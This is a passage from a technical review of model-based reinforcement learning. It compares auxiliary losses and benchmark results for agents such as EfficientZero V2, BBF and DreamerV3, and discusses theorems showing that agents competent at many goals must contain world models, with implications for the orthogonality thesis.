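The gain depended on having a model in both phases. An agent that explored with Q-learning and then switched to MuZero scored 6.2%, and one that switched from MuZero to Q-learning scored 8.8%. Walker and colleagues also reset parts of the explorer before fine-tuning. Resetting the dynamics function and the networks that compute rewards, values and policies from its predictions made the agent worse, so the model held reusable knowledge. Resetting the policy that guides the search also made the agent worse, so some of what transferred was a tendency to move around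 and try things rather than knowledge of what follows from an action.

The advantage was smaller on RoboDesk and ML-10. On RoboDesk, where a robot arm works at the same desk with the same objects in both phases, exploration made later learning faster but did not raise the final success rate. On ML-10, where the objects are unfamiliar, the agent that had explored was slightly ahead of an untrained agent for about 20 million frames and then lost its lead.

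These experiments can't show whether self-prediction helps transfer, because all the agents, including the Q-learning ones, were trained with that loss. But the loss alone did not produce the result in Crafter, since agents trained with it scored both 4.4% and 16.4%.

### Separating the loss from the data

The cleanest way to compare losses is to train a network with each one on the same recorded play. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for encoders in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a large image network on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games, froze most of it, and fine-tuned the rest on three groups of games: the same 50, ten new games of similar kinds, and five with quite different tasks, such as matching colours.

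Losses that use only images or video helped in all three groups of games. Losses that fit rewards gave the best results on the original 50 games, but their advantage shrank on the new ones. SPR, which also uses the agent's actions, belongs to a group of methods that did well on the original games and similar ones but added little on the five unusual ones. This is good evidence for the second reason that Anand and colleagues proposed, that reward-based training specialises the features. But the evidence concerns encoders rather than models used for planning, and the new games changed the images and rules as well as the reward.

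Kim and colleagues also held the loss fixed and changed the data. They compared two equally large sets of recordings from the first fifth of another agent's training. One covered the whole period, and the other came only from its end, when the agent was most skilled. The more skilled play led to better results on the original games, but the mixture worked better on unfamiliar ones, especially the five unusual games. The researchers suggest that skilled play in Atari is repetitive, so it shows the network less variety.

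Data quality also affects whether a model helps. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) compared model-free agents with an agent that plans using a self-predictive model, all trained on recordings without rewards. The model-free agents did best when good data was plentiful. The planner was better at handling new layouts, combining pieces of different recordings, and learning from small amounts of data.

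The largest comparison of losses for reward-free world models is *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), which combined 24 exploration rewards with three versions of Dreamer: DreamerV3, which reconstructs its observations, and the decoder-free R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer. Some exploration rewards favour surprising or uncertain outcomes (curiosity), some favour rarely visited states, and some favour actions with clearly distinguishable effects. During exploration, a stop-gradient kept task rewards from training the world model, so they trained only a separate predictor. Keller and colleagues used this predictor to train a policy in imagination for each task.

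Curiosity combined with reconstruction was the best recipe overall, but no version of Dreamer won everywhere:

- In Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, reconstruction gave the best zero-shot results with curiosity and with rewards for rare states. The decoder-free versions did better with rewards for distinguishable effects.
- A simulated walker explored in an environment meant for standing, and then had to stand, walk and run. With images, reconstruction worked particularly well. With direct measurements of the joints, R2-Dreamer produced some of the strongest results.
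- When the walker practised running for another 200,000 steps using joint measurements, the best results again came from R2-Dreamer.

Reconstruction therefore outperforms other losses in some visual environments, even losses that had matched it on ordinary benchmarks. Keller and colleagues caution that the representation-learning methods they compared also differed in their extra networks and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses.

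The agent computes its exploration reward from the world model's memory, so changing the loss also changes where the agent goes and what it records. If reconstruction performs best in Craftax, the decoder may have produced a better model from the same experience, or it may have led the agent to better experience. Training all three versions on the same recordings would separate these possibilities.

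### How many rewards can one model serve?

So far, the answer seems to depend on the environment. Keller and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 25 control tasks, using joint measurements as input. With several exploration rewards, a million steps of exploration produced a model good enough to train a new policy that matched an agent trained on the task itself. For a single simulated body with simple physics, a model learned without the task's reward can therefore be nearly general across goals.

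Craftax is harder, because an agent has to gather materials, make tools and use them to reach the next stage. The best zero-shot result there was 51% of what an agent trained on the task achieved. Even with the reward supplied, the model could not support much of the later game. Raising the number of policy updates inside the model from 5,000 to 50,000 improved zero-shot play, but 500,000 brought no further gain, and longer training made the agent worse at adapting to the real game afterwards. Keller and colleagues suspect that the model predicts familiar situations well but the steps beyond them badly, so longer training in it makes the policy more committed to what is familiar.

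The model was still a useful starting point. After 500,000 steps with the task reward, the best pre-trained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, though this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration used for pre-training.

Results were less consistent in a simulated kitchen. One exploration reward led to a model with which the robot always opened the microwave. Only one of the 24 rewards led to any success with a stove burner, at 20%. None led to success with a hinged cabinet, so even the model that worked every time for the microwave failed there.

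Self-prediction can also produce a reusable model without a decoder. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, made it the main training objective instead of an addition to a reward-based one. Their agent learns from recordings without rewards. One encoder, $\phi$, describes the current state, and another, $\psi$, provides the features from which rewards can later be built. A predictor $T$ estimates the discounted sum of those features along the future path of a policy labelled $z$:

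$$\left\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z)-\operatorname{sg}\left[\psi(s')+\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\right]\right\rVert^2$$

This is the Bellman update with features in place of rewards, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. Given a new reward, the agent uses some labelled examples to fit it as a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)\approx\psi(s)^\top z$. The agent also uses these weights to select the policy it has already trained for that reward.

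Suppose one feature indicates that a drawer is open and another that the arm is touching a cup. The new reward is 2 for the first and −1 for the second. If the predicted discounted sums of these features after an action are 0.9 and 0.5, the action's value is $2\times0.9-1\times0.5=1.3$. The agent can calculate this without new planning or further experience.

Bagatella and colleagues tested this method on 65 movement, navigation and object-handling tasks, using 13 sets of recordings. It matched or beat the best comparable methods, and its advantage was clearest when the agent learned from images.

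With this formula, the agent can handle any reward that is a weighted sum of its features, provided that its predictions are accurate. It can only approximate other rewards. For example, if no combination of features tracks the lamp's colour, no weights can express a reward for green.

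## Have the strongest agents converged on these losses?

Researchers tend to keep losses that raise an agent's score, so if richer models improve benchmark results, the leading agents should by now share losses that enrich their models. Most of them do. But these agents differ in what they predict, several are built on the same earlier agents, and some of the highest scores come from agents with poor models.

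### What the leading agents predict

*EfficientZero V2* keeps EfficientZero's consistency loss and extends its search to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that does no planning and combines SPR's self-prediction loss with a much larger network.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) presents an agent for simulated robots that samples many action sequences, runs them through its model, and shifts later samples towards those with the highest predicted returns. The model predicts its own next latent state, the reward and the value, and has no decoder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control.

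Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that models of the environment help mainly through the features they produce. Their agent, MR.Q, predicts latent states, rewards and episode endings but doesn't plan. *NASDAQ* describes another model-free agent, which predicts the next observation instead of latent states. OG-SPR, from Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, predicts both. DIAMOND (2024) trains its policy on game screens generated by a diffusion model.

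The control scores below are averages over the same 28 simulated tasks, each with a maximum of 1,000.

| Agent | Year | What it predicts besides value | Does it plan before acting? | Headline score | Without the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Next latent state, reward, search policy | Yes | Atari 100k: mean 2.43, median 1.29 | Not among its main ablations |
| BBF | 2023 | Future latent states | No | Atari 100k: mean 2.25, median 0.92 | Substantially worse |
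| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Observation, next latent state, reward, episode end | No, it trains a policy inside the model | Atari 100k: mean 1.25, median 0.49 | Much worse without image gradients |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Next screen | No, it trains a policy inside the model | Pong: 19.7 out of 21 | Not removable, since the policy trains on these screens |
| TD-MPC2 | 2023 | Next latent state, reward | Yes | Control from measurements: 783 | Not among its main ablations |
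| MR.Q | 2025 | Next latent state, reward, episode end | No | Control from measurements: 791 | About 190 points lower without all three |
| NASDAQ | 2026 | Next observation (and near-term reward in image tasks) | No | Control from measurements: 805 | 744 |
| OG-SPR | 2026 | Future latent states, next observation, near-term reward | No | Control from images: 626 | 608 without latent prediction, 615 without observation prediction |

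All eight agents learn to predict more than rewards and values. Six predict their own encodings of what comes next, while NASDAQ and DIAMOND predict only the observations. The agents differ more in their use of planning and decoders.

EfficientZero V2 and BBF score far higher than the other agents on Atari 100k. Their self-prediction losses are very similar, but only EfficientZero V2 plans. It beats BBF in 16 of the 26 games, and its designers credit the learned model and the search. However, its higher mean depends on one game, Asterix, where it scored 61,810 against BBF's 3,946. That game adds 0.27 to the difference between their means, which is only 0.18 in total.

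On control tasks where the agent receives physical measurements, NASDAQ, MR.Q and TD-MPC2 score within 22 points of each other despite quite different designs, while DreamerV3 averages only 530. When the agent receives images instead, OG-SPR scores highest in its own paper's comparison. EfficientZero V2 reports a higher average, 726, but its 20 tasks leave out the simulated dog and humanoid, where scores are usually very low.

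### The cost of removing the loss

When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the self-prediction loss from BBF, its performance dropped substantially across 15 runs. BBF's components generally helped even more on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark.

The loss still accounts for little of BBF's progress over earlier agents. SR-SPR, the agent BBF was based on, has the same loss but scores about 0.45 lower on the interquartile mean. *Reinforcement Learning* ranks self-prediction sixth among BBF's ingredients, after the larger network, more updates per step of play, periodic resets of the weights, a changing number of rewards in the value target, and weight decay. Enlarging SR-SPR's network without other changes made its performance collapse, so self-prediction was not enough to make a large network work.

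Ablations of MR.Q and NASDAQ cover four benchmarks. Gym is a set of five tasks with simulated walking robots, and its scores are scaled so that a version of the older agent TD3 gets 1. The Atari scores are human-normalised means after 1 million steps for MR.Q and 100,000 for NASDAQ.

| Benchmark | MR.Q: change without its three predictions | NASDAQ: without added losses, then with observation prediction |
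|---|---|---|
| Gym | −0.56 | 1.55 → 1.79 |
| Control from measurements | −190 | 744 → 805 |
| Control from images | −70 | 422 → 589 |
| Atari | −0.78 | 0.38 → 0.86 |

Fujimoto and colleagues removed all of MR.Q's predictions at once, so their results don't isolate latent prediction.

NASDAQ's gains with images are large partly because its baseline was weak. Without the added losses it scored 422, while DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that relies on augmented images and has no predictive loss, scores 510. About half of NASDAQ's 167-point gain therefore only brings it level with DrQ-v2. On Atari 100k, observation prediction alone raised the mean but left the median at 0.16.

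Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction more directly by removing each from the same agent, OG-SPR. The raw averages in the table above changed by less than 20 points. They also rescaled each task by DrQ-v2's score, which gives more weight to tasks that DrQ-v2 barely learns. On that scale, the mean fell from 5.05 to 2.62 without latent prediction and to 4.29 without observation prediction, while the interquartile mean fell only when latent prediction was removed. The case for adding observation prediction to latent prediction therefore depends on large relative gains in a few hard tasks.

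How the loss connects to the network also matters. OG-SPR has two small linear layers, called adapters, that keep latent prediction from acting directly on the features that the value network uses. Without the adapters, the agent averaged 597, less than the 608 it reached with no latent prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss then constrains the shared features too much. Even the full agent showed no clear gain over SPR on Atari 100k, with an interquartile mean of 0.42 against SPR's 0.43.

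### Pressure from training and pressure from designers

Training an agent to score well can make its model represent more of the environment. If the corridor gave a reward only when the lamp was green, MuZero's ordinary loss would train the encoder to represent the lamp, because the agent could not predict its rewards otherwise. If the lamp never affects the reward, the model has to represent it only if a researcher adds a loss such as next-observation prediction. The researcher will keep that loss if the agent scores higher, even if representing the lamp didn't contribute to the improvement.

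MuZero's recovery of the car's position and velocity in Mountain Car illustrates pressure from training.

BBF, MR.Q, NASDAQ and OG-SPR illustrate pressure from designers. Their ablations are also evidence against pressure from training, at least with limited data. If rewards and values alone had produced equally useful features, removing the other predictions would have barely hurt performance. TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 also use latent prediction because their designers chose it, but their main ablations test other components, which leaves less evidence about whether the agents need it. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND were designed to predict images from the start.

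EfficientZero's encoder kept enough information to reconstruct the current screen even without the consistency loss, but a decoder could reconstruct screens from predicted states only when the model was trained with that loss.

The automated search for auxiliary losses is a purer example of selection by score, because an algorithm chose the losses instead of designers. It also arrived at predicting latent states, though its starting population was weighted towards such losses.

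Designers' choices also depend on which benchmark they use. When Fujimoto and colleagues shortened MR.Q's predictions to a single step, its score rose by 0.07 on Gym but fell by 0.33 on Atari. A team that tested only on Gym would have had a reason to drop the longer predictions.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether their losses changed the information in OG-SPR's features. They froze the trained networks and fitted linear predictors of the robot's physical state, which the agent never sees directly. Features trained with latent prediction tended to be better for estimating the current state, and features trained with observation prediction were generally better for estimating the next one. The full agent fell between the two on the next state. So the choice of loss did change the information in the features. But every agent in this test had at least one of the two losses, so the test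 doesn't show how much of the physical state an agent would capture from rewards and values alone.

### Strong agents without the extra losses

MuZero remains the most important counterexample, since it reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi without these losses. In later experiments, adding a consistency loss gave no clear benefit in Go or TicTacToe. Board games probably suit MuZero's original loss because the agent can generate as many games as it needs, and because most of what is on the board can affect who wins.

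A version of *NASDAQ* without auxiliary losses is a counterexample from robot control. It averaged 744 on the 28 tasks with physical measurements, well above DreamerV3's 530 and not far below MR.Q's 791. In Gym, its mean was slightly higher than MR.Q's. Putting all the measurements on a similar scale helped this agent much more than predicting them did. Rescaling raised its average from 593 to 744, and predicting the next observation then added 61 points.

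This result is less surprising given that the measurements already list the robot's joint positions and speeds, so the encoder doesn't have to discover them as it would from images. Reward-based training may be enough when the observation already describes the state well.

Predicting raw measurements can hurt performance. OFENet, an earlier agent that does this, scored 66 on a task where a simulated dog must run, while MR.Q scored 300. Measurements with a wide range of values dominated OFENet's loss, so the others had little effect on what it learned. This is the reverse of the problem in Pong, where the ball adds too little to the loss.

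The evidence on reconstruction is also mixed. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a representation with too much information can slow learning and keep an agent from reaching the best policy. TD-MPC2 and the decoder-free versions of Dreamer show that an agent can be strong without a decoder. But in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot policy improved less when the researchers removed the decoder from its world model.

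They contrast this with LeWorldModel, which planned better without a decoder, and suggest that planning benefits from compact states, while learning a policy benefits from more detail. That would fit TD-MPC2, which plans, but it can't be a general rule, because R2-Dreamer learns a policy inside its model without a decoder and performs about as well as DreamerV3 on standard control tasks. Morihira and colleagues kept the other parts of DreamerV3 the same, so differences in the policy-learning method can't explain that result.

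### High scores from weak models

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests whether a high score implies a good world model. The researchers reproduced five agents that learn a policy inside a world model: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They froze each trained world model and used the agent's own method to train a new policy entirely inside it. They then tested the new policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

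| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of these agents play Pong very well, but no new policy trained inside their models learned to win. When an independently trained policy controlled the simulated games, balls disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced off paddles incorrectly. The researchers also tested every agent except DIAMOND on all 26 Atari 100k games. For each agent, the new policies did worse than the original in at least 22 games. The researchers trained each original agent only once, but the differences are large and appear across many games.

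A model can apparently help an agent without being a reliable simulator. During normal training, the agent keeps collecting new play and correcting the model around its current behaviour, so the model may only have to be accurate there. The researchers tested this idea by freezing the models partway through training while the policies continued to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER showed a weaker effect, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results followed no steady pattern. Constant correction therefore explains only part of the gap between how much a model helps and how reliably it simulates.

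All five agents train on images, so their designers had already given them a loss that covers far more than the reward. Even so, competition for Atari scores did not produce models that could simulate Pong properly, which weakens the claim that competition selects for richer models.

The researchers then added a loss for the pixels that show the ball, which they located with an image-segmentation program. They trained new models on the same recorded play with and without this loss. For four of the five designs, policies trained in the models with the loss scored about 6 to 12 points higher, though all remained far below 21. The researchers had to decide that the ball mattered, so the pressure to model it again came from designers. They had little reason to add the loss just to raise Pong scores, since four of the agents were already winning.

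### How much the agreement proves

Atari 100k allows so little play that it favours losses that extract more information from each screen. The lead of *EfficientZero V2* over other agents narrows when they all get more data, but more data doesn't always close the gap. BBF stayed ahead of SPR and SR-SPR up to 1 million steps. On a humanoid walking task, OG-SPR scored 15 after 500,000 steps, against a best of 3 among the other agents, and 316 after 2 million, against a best of 54. These comparisons are between whole agents, so they don't show whether the extra losses caused the lasting advantage.

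Network size is another confound. DreamerV3 beats MR.Q and NASDAQ on Atari 100k, but with about 200 million parameters it is 40 times the size of NASDAQ. When Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on recordings from 80 tasks, increasing its size from 1 million to 317 million parameters raised its score from 16.0 to 70.6 out of 100, with the same losses throughout.

The agents were also not developed independently. BBF's loss comes from SPR by way of SR-SPR, and EfficientZero V2's comes from EfficientZero. OG-SPR's basic design comes from MR.Q, and Liu and colleagues began their search for a loss weight at SPR's value of 2. Schwarzer led both SPR and BBF, and D'Oro worked on both SR-SPR and MR.Q. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses BBF, including its self-prediction loss, as a reference for using larger networks. *JEDI* (2026) moves DIAMOND's diffusion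 model into a latent space and changes only two of its settings. A successful loss can spread through such copying even if it is no longer why the newer agents do well.

Published comparisons can exaggerate progress too. The Atari 100k tables for NASDAQ and OG-SPR leave out EfficientZero V2 and BBF, whose mean scores are more than twice as high. Reported scores for the same baseline also vary between papers. On the same 28 image-based control tasks, DreamerV3 averages 463 in the NASDAQ paper and 536 in the OG-SPR paper. That 73-point difference is larger than OG-SPR's 27-point lead over MR.Q.

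Tuning can also favour a new agent. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of OG-SPR's latent-prediction loss using two of the 28 tasks on which they later evaluated it. One of the two was making the dog run, where OG-SPR made its largest relative gain among the four dog tasks. The humanoid tasks weren't used to choose the weight, so this tuning can't explain the much larger gains on them as directly.

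## Does high performance require a model richer than the reward?

An agent with a single reward can in principle perform perfectly with a model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect its values. The agent in the corridor, for example, loses nothing by treating the lamp's colour as random. Since 2025, several researchers have proved that this no longer holds when an agent has to be competent at many goals. Their theorems also bear on the older philosophical question of whether someone could give a capable agent a different goal without changing its knowledge.

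### How little one reward requires

Training a small model to capture everything can make it worse. Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting a limited model to predict the next state as well as possible can produce one that isn't value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model of the same kind exists.

Suppose a tiny model can track either the cell or the lamp, but not both, and the agent spent 90% of its recorded steps in A and 10% in B. If the model doesn't track the lamp, guessing its colour adds an average of 0.69 nats of prediction error per step. If it doesn't track the cell, guessing it from these frequencies adds only 0.33. The model with the best predictions therefore tracks the lamp. It can't distinguish A from B, whose values are 0.9 and 1, whereas a model that tracks the cell gets both values right.

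The best policy for one reward also reveals little about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives an exact figure for agents that see the whole state and receive a reward that depends on it. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, an observer who learns the optimal deterministic policy gains

$$|\mathcal{S}|\log_2|\mathcal{A}|\ \text{bits}$$

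about an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions. The figure is the same for every reward function that isn't constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits. A complete model of that environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about a fortieth of a bit for each.

In the corridor, the best policy chooses whether to move or wait in each of four situations (two cells and two colours). We can't infer from those four choices that the lamp alternates. A trained network may still contain more information than we can infer from its policy, as EfficientZero's encoder did even without the consistency loss, but earning the reward doesn't require it.

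### Competence at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many goals. They assumed an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input, and follows a deterministic policy.

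A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a particular state or taking a particular action, immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The failure rate $\delta$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent has to achieve it with probability at least 0.4. The agent must stay within this limit for every goal up to depth $n$.

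Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ from the policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0$, the error bound at depth 2 is 0.71, which is useless because a guess of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 51, the bound falls to 0.10, or 0.14 if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. So an agent that achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every goal of that depth must still have learned a good deal about its environment.

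The bound is weaker for rare events. At depth 51 with no failures, a transition with probability 0.01 has an error bound of 0.02, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited horizon may not need to learn such transitions.

### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose pressing a worn switch changes a lamp's colour with probability 0.7. The agent has to press the switch ten times, and its first action commits it to betting either that the switch will work at most $r$ times or that it will work more than $r$ times.

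| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ successes | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal agent changes its bet when $r$ goes from 6 to 7. An observer can infer from this that the switch works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would narrow the range, and similar bets about every other transition would reveal the whole model.

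An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could choose the wrong bet at $r=7$, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It would then change its bet at 8 instead of 7, so the failure rate makes the estimate less precise.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that the agents could handle at a low average failure rate.

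### Immediate goals reveal nothing

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, where the agent must reach the desired state right after its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even knowing a policy that is optimal for all such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If pressing the switch turns the lamp green with probability 0.9 and waiting does so with probability 0.1, the agent should press. It should also press if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour doesn't require a model, though the agent may still have one.

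MuZero maximises reward over a long future, so it is not short-sighted in this sense. But it pursues one objective per game, so it doesn't meet the main theorem's assumptions either.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The main theorem applies to agents that already accept many goals. Its proof uses only a small part of all possible goals, but these include bets about every transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so 50 bets on each make 100,000 goals. An agent trained on Breakout is given no such goals and has no input for receiving them. High scores in Breakout therefore don't imply that the agent has learned more than the score requires.

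The theorem also concerns information an observer can recover from a policy. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent plans with a model. A large table that lists the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, although it contains no dynamics function and could not run a search.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) gives a more selective result for agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and good play leads through that state in both, a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish them there. For example, if the corridor forks and the left branch is blocked in some episodes, the agent has to remember which branch is open once it has found out. The result doesn't require the agent to remember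 whether the lamp alternates or changes at random if the environments differ only in that respect and the lamp never affects the reward.

To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues had to assume more than good performance on the original goals. They also assumed that the memory contains enough information to predict the values of extra goals, each of which tests what happens one step later.

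### Objections and repairs

The theorem makes strong assumptions, whereas real agents act partly at random and rarely see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to both cases, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing.

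Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts" lists about 126 trillion alternative sequences. The new proof, which again assumes a deterministic agent, needs only two alternatives at a time. For example, the agent might choose between one success in one attempt and five failures in five attempts. An optimal agent prefers the single success if the probability of success is above about 0.245. Varying the numbers of successes and failures narrows the estimate of this probability, and the error shrinks faster with depth than in the original theorem.

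Cifuentes raises three doubts about what these results mean:

- After the first choice, the agent can achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random in the version for partly hidden environments. It will reach the right state eventually, and the goals have no time limit. The agent has to know which bet is better, but it doesn't have to know how to get anywhere.
- If being slow had a cost, random movement would no longer be optimal, and the theorem might fail.
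- The goals refer to the true state even when the agent can't see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden dynamics.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about future observations, so success is observable. Low regret then requires memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different prospects. But low regret doesn't generally allow an observer to recover the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations.

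Nayebi also replaced the demand for competence at every goal with a limit on average regret, the shortfall from the best possible success rate. The reason this works is clearest for a single bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. Choosing the worse option with probability $w$ gives a relative shortfall of

$$\frac{0.4}{0.7}\,w\approx0.57\,w$$

An agent whose shortfall is at most 0.05 can therefore choose the worse option no more than about 9% of the time. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the agent could choose the worse option every time and still have a shortfall of only 0.04. Good performance therefore requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its goals test and that greatly affect its success. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test.

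This agrees with value equivalence, where adding policies and functions leaves fewer admissible models. In these theorems, adding goals leaves fewer models that fit a competent agent's choices. In both cases, the tasks determine how much the agent has to represent.

### World models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenged the assumption of uniform competence. They proved that if an agent's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth. Small shortfalls can compound over long goals. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete each of 500 independent sub-goals is less than 1% as likely to complete them all.

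This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But it undermines the idea that one could learn an imperfect agent's model to any accuracy by testing the agent on ever longer goals, since the agent's failure rate wouldn't stay the same as the goals got longer.

Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition, and ask whether the agent is competent at those. For a failure rate below one half, the error on a transition that passes their test is at most

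$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

The table compares the two bounds for $P=0.5$.

| Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Bound with uniform competence | Bound for one certified transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 51 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The local bound is much tighter for reliable agents at moderate depths. It is worse for unreliable agents, and greater depth doesn't remove the part of the bound that comes from failures.

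The certificate also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it. The test checks whether that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, and rejects the transition if it doesn't. Some of the accuracy of the certified transitions therefore comes from discarding inaccurate ones. The method can audit an agent in a known environment, but it can't be used to discover how an unknown environment works.

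Lu and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour can be misleading for goals at which it is not competent, because one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy looks competent. Without outside information, an observer could mistake an agent that fails in the real environment for one that succeeds in an imaginary one.

They demonstrated the certificate in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent found nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, it often got stuck in loops. But this agent planned with a model they had built by counting transitions during random walks. The experiment shows that their method can find the accurate parts of a model they supplied, but not that an agent trained only on rewards would learn such a model.

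### From richer models to exchangeable goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that the intelligence and final goals of artificial agents can vary independently. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. World models suggest another route to a similar conclusion:

1. Competition favours agents with richer models.
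2. Richer models are goal-general, so they can be used to plan for rewards that the agent was not trained on.
3. Someone could therefore exchange a capable agent's goal and keep its knowledge.

Different authors support or reject different steps, and each step needs a condition that the short version leaves out.

**Competition favours richer models if it tests many goals.** Richens and colleagues conclude that agents can't become general without learning a world model. Their theorem supports this conclusion when agents compete across a wide range of goals. When they compete on a single reward, the evidence is mixed. Losses that enrich the model often raise scores, but several agents play Pong very well with poor models.

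*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) gives a reason to expect competition on a single task to favour specialised agents over general ones. A fully general agent has to store information that its current goal doesn't need, and has to plan afresh where a specialised agent can act from habit. That flexibility is wasted if the agent only does one task. On this view, interchangeable goals are one end of a trade-off with specialisation rather than the normal result of greater capability.

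*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that competition favours agents whose world models grow, but concludes that competition also restricts their goals. Among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that encourage intelligence, keeping options open and better world models should have an advantage. This claim is about which goals would survive, though an engineer might still be able to replace a surviving goal. Benchmarks such as Atari 100k can't test the claim, because every agent in a given game has the same reward function.

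**A richer model generalizes to a new goal only if it includes the information that goal requires.** A model can contain far more than its original reward requires and still lack that information. If it records the corridor's lamp but not a second lamp behind the agent, the agent cannot use it to plan how to earn a reward for the second lamp.

Richens and colleagues argue that an accurate model can produce good policies for any well-defined objective without more experience. This is true if the model covers the whole environment and is sufficiently accurate. But their theorem assumes that an agent can already pursue many goals and concludes that it has a model. The argument for exchangeable goals is about an agent with one goal, so applying the theorem to that agent would assume what the argument is meant to prove.

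Accuracy also matters. At depth 51, the theorem allows an estimate of 0 for a transition whose true probability is 0.01. A planner using that estimate would treat the transition as impossible, even if a new reward depended on it.

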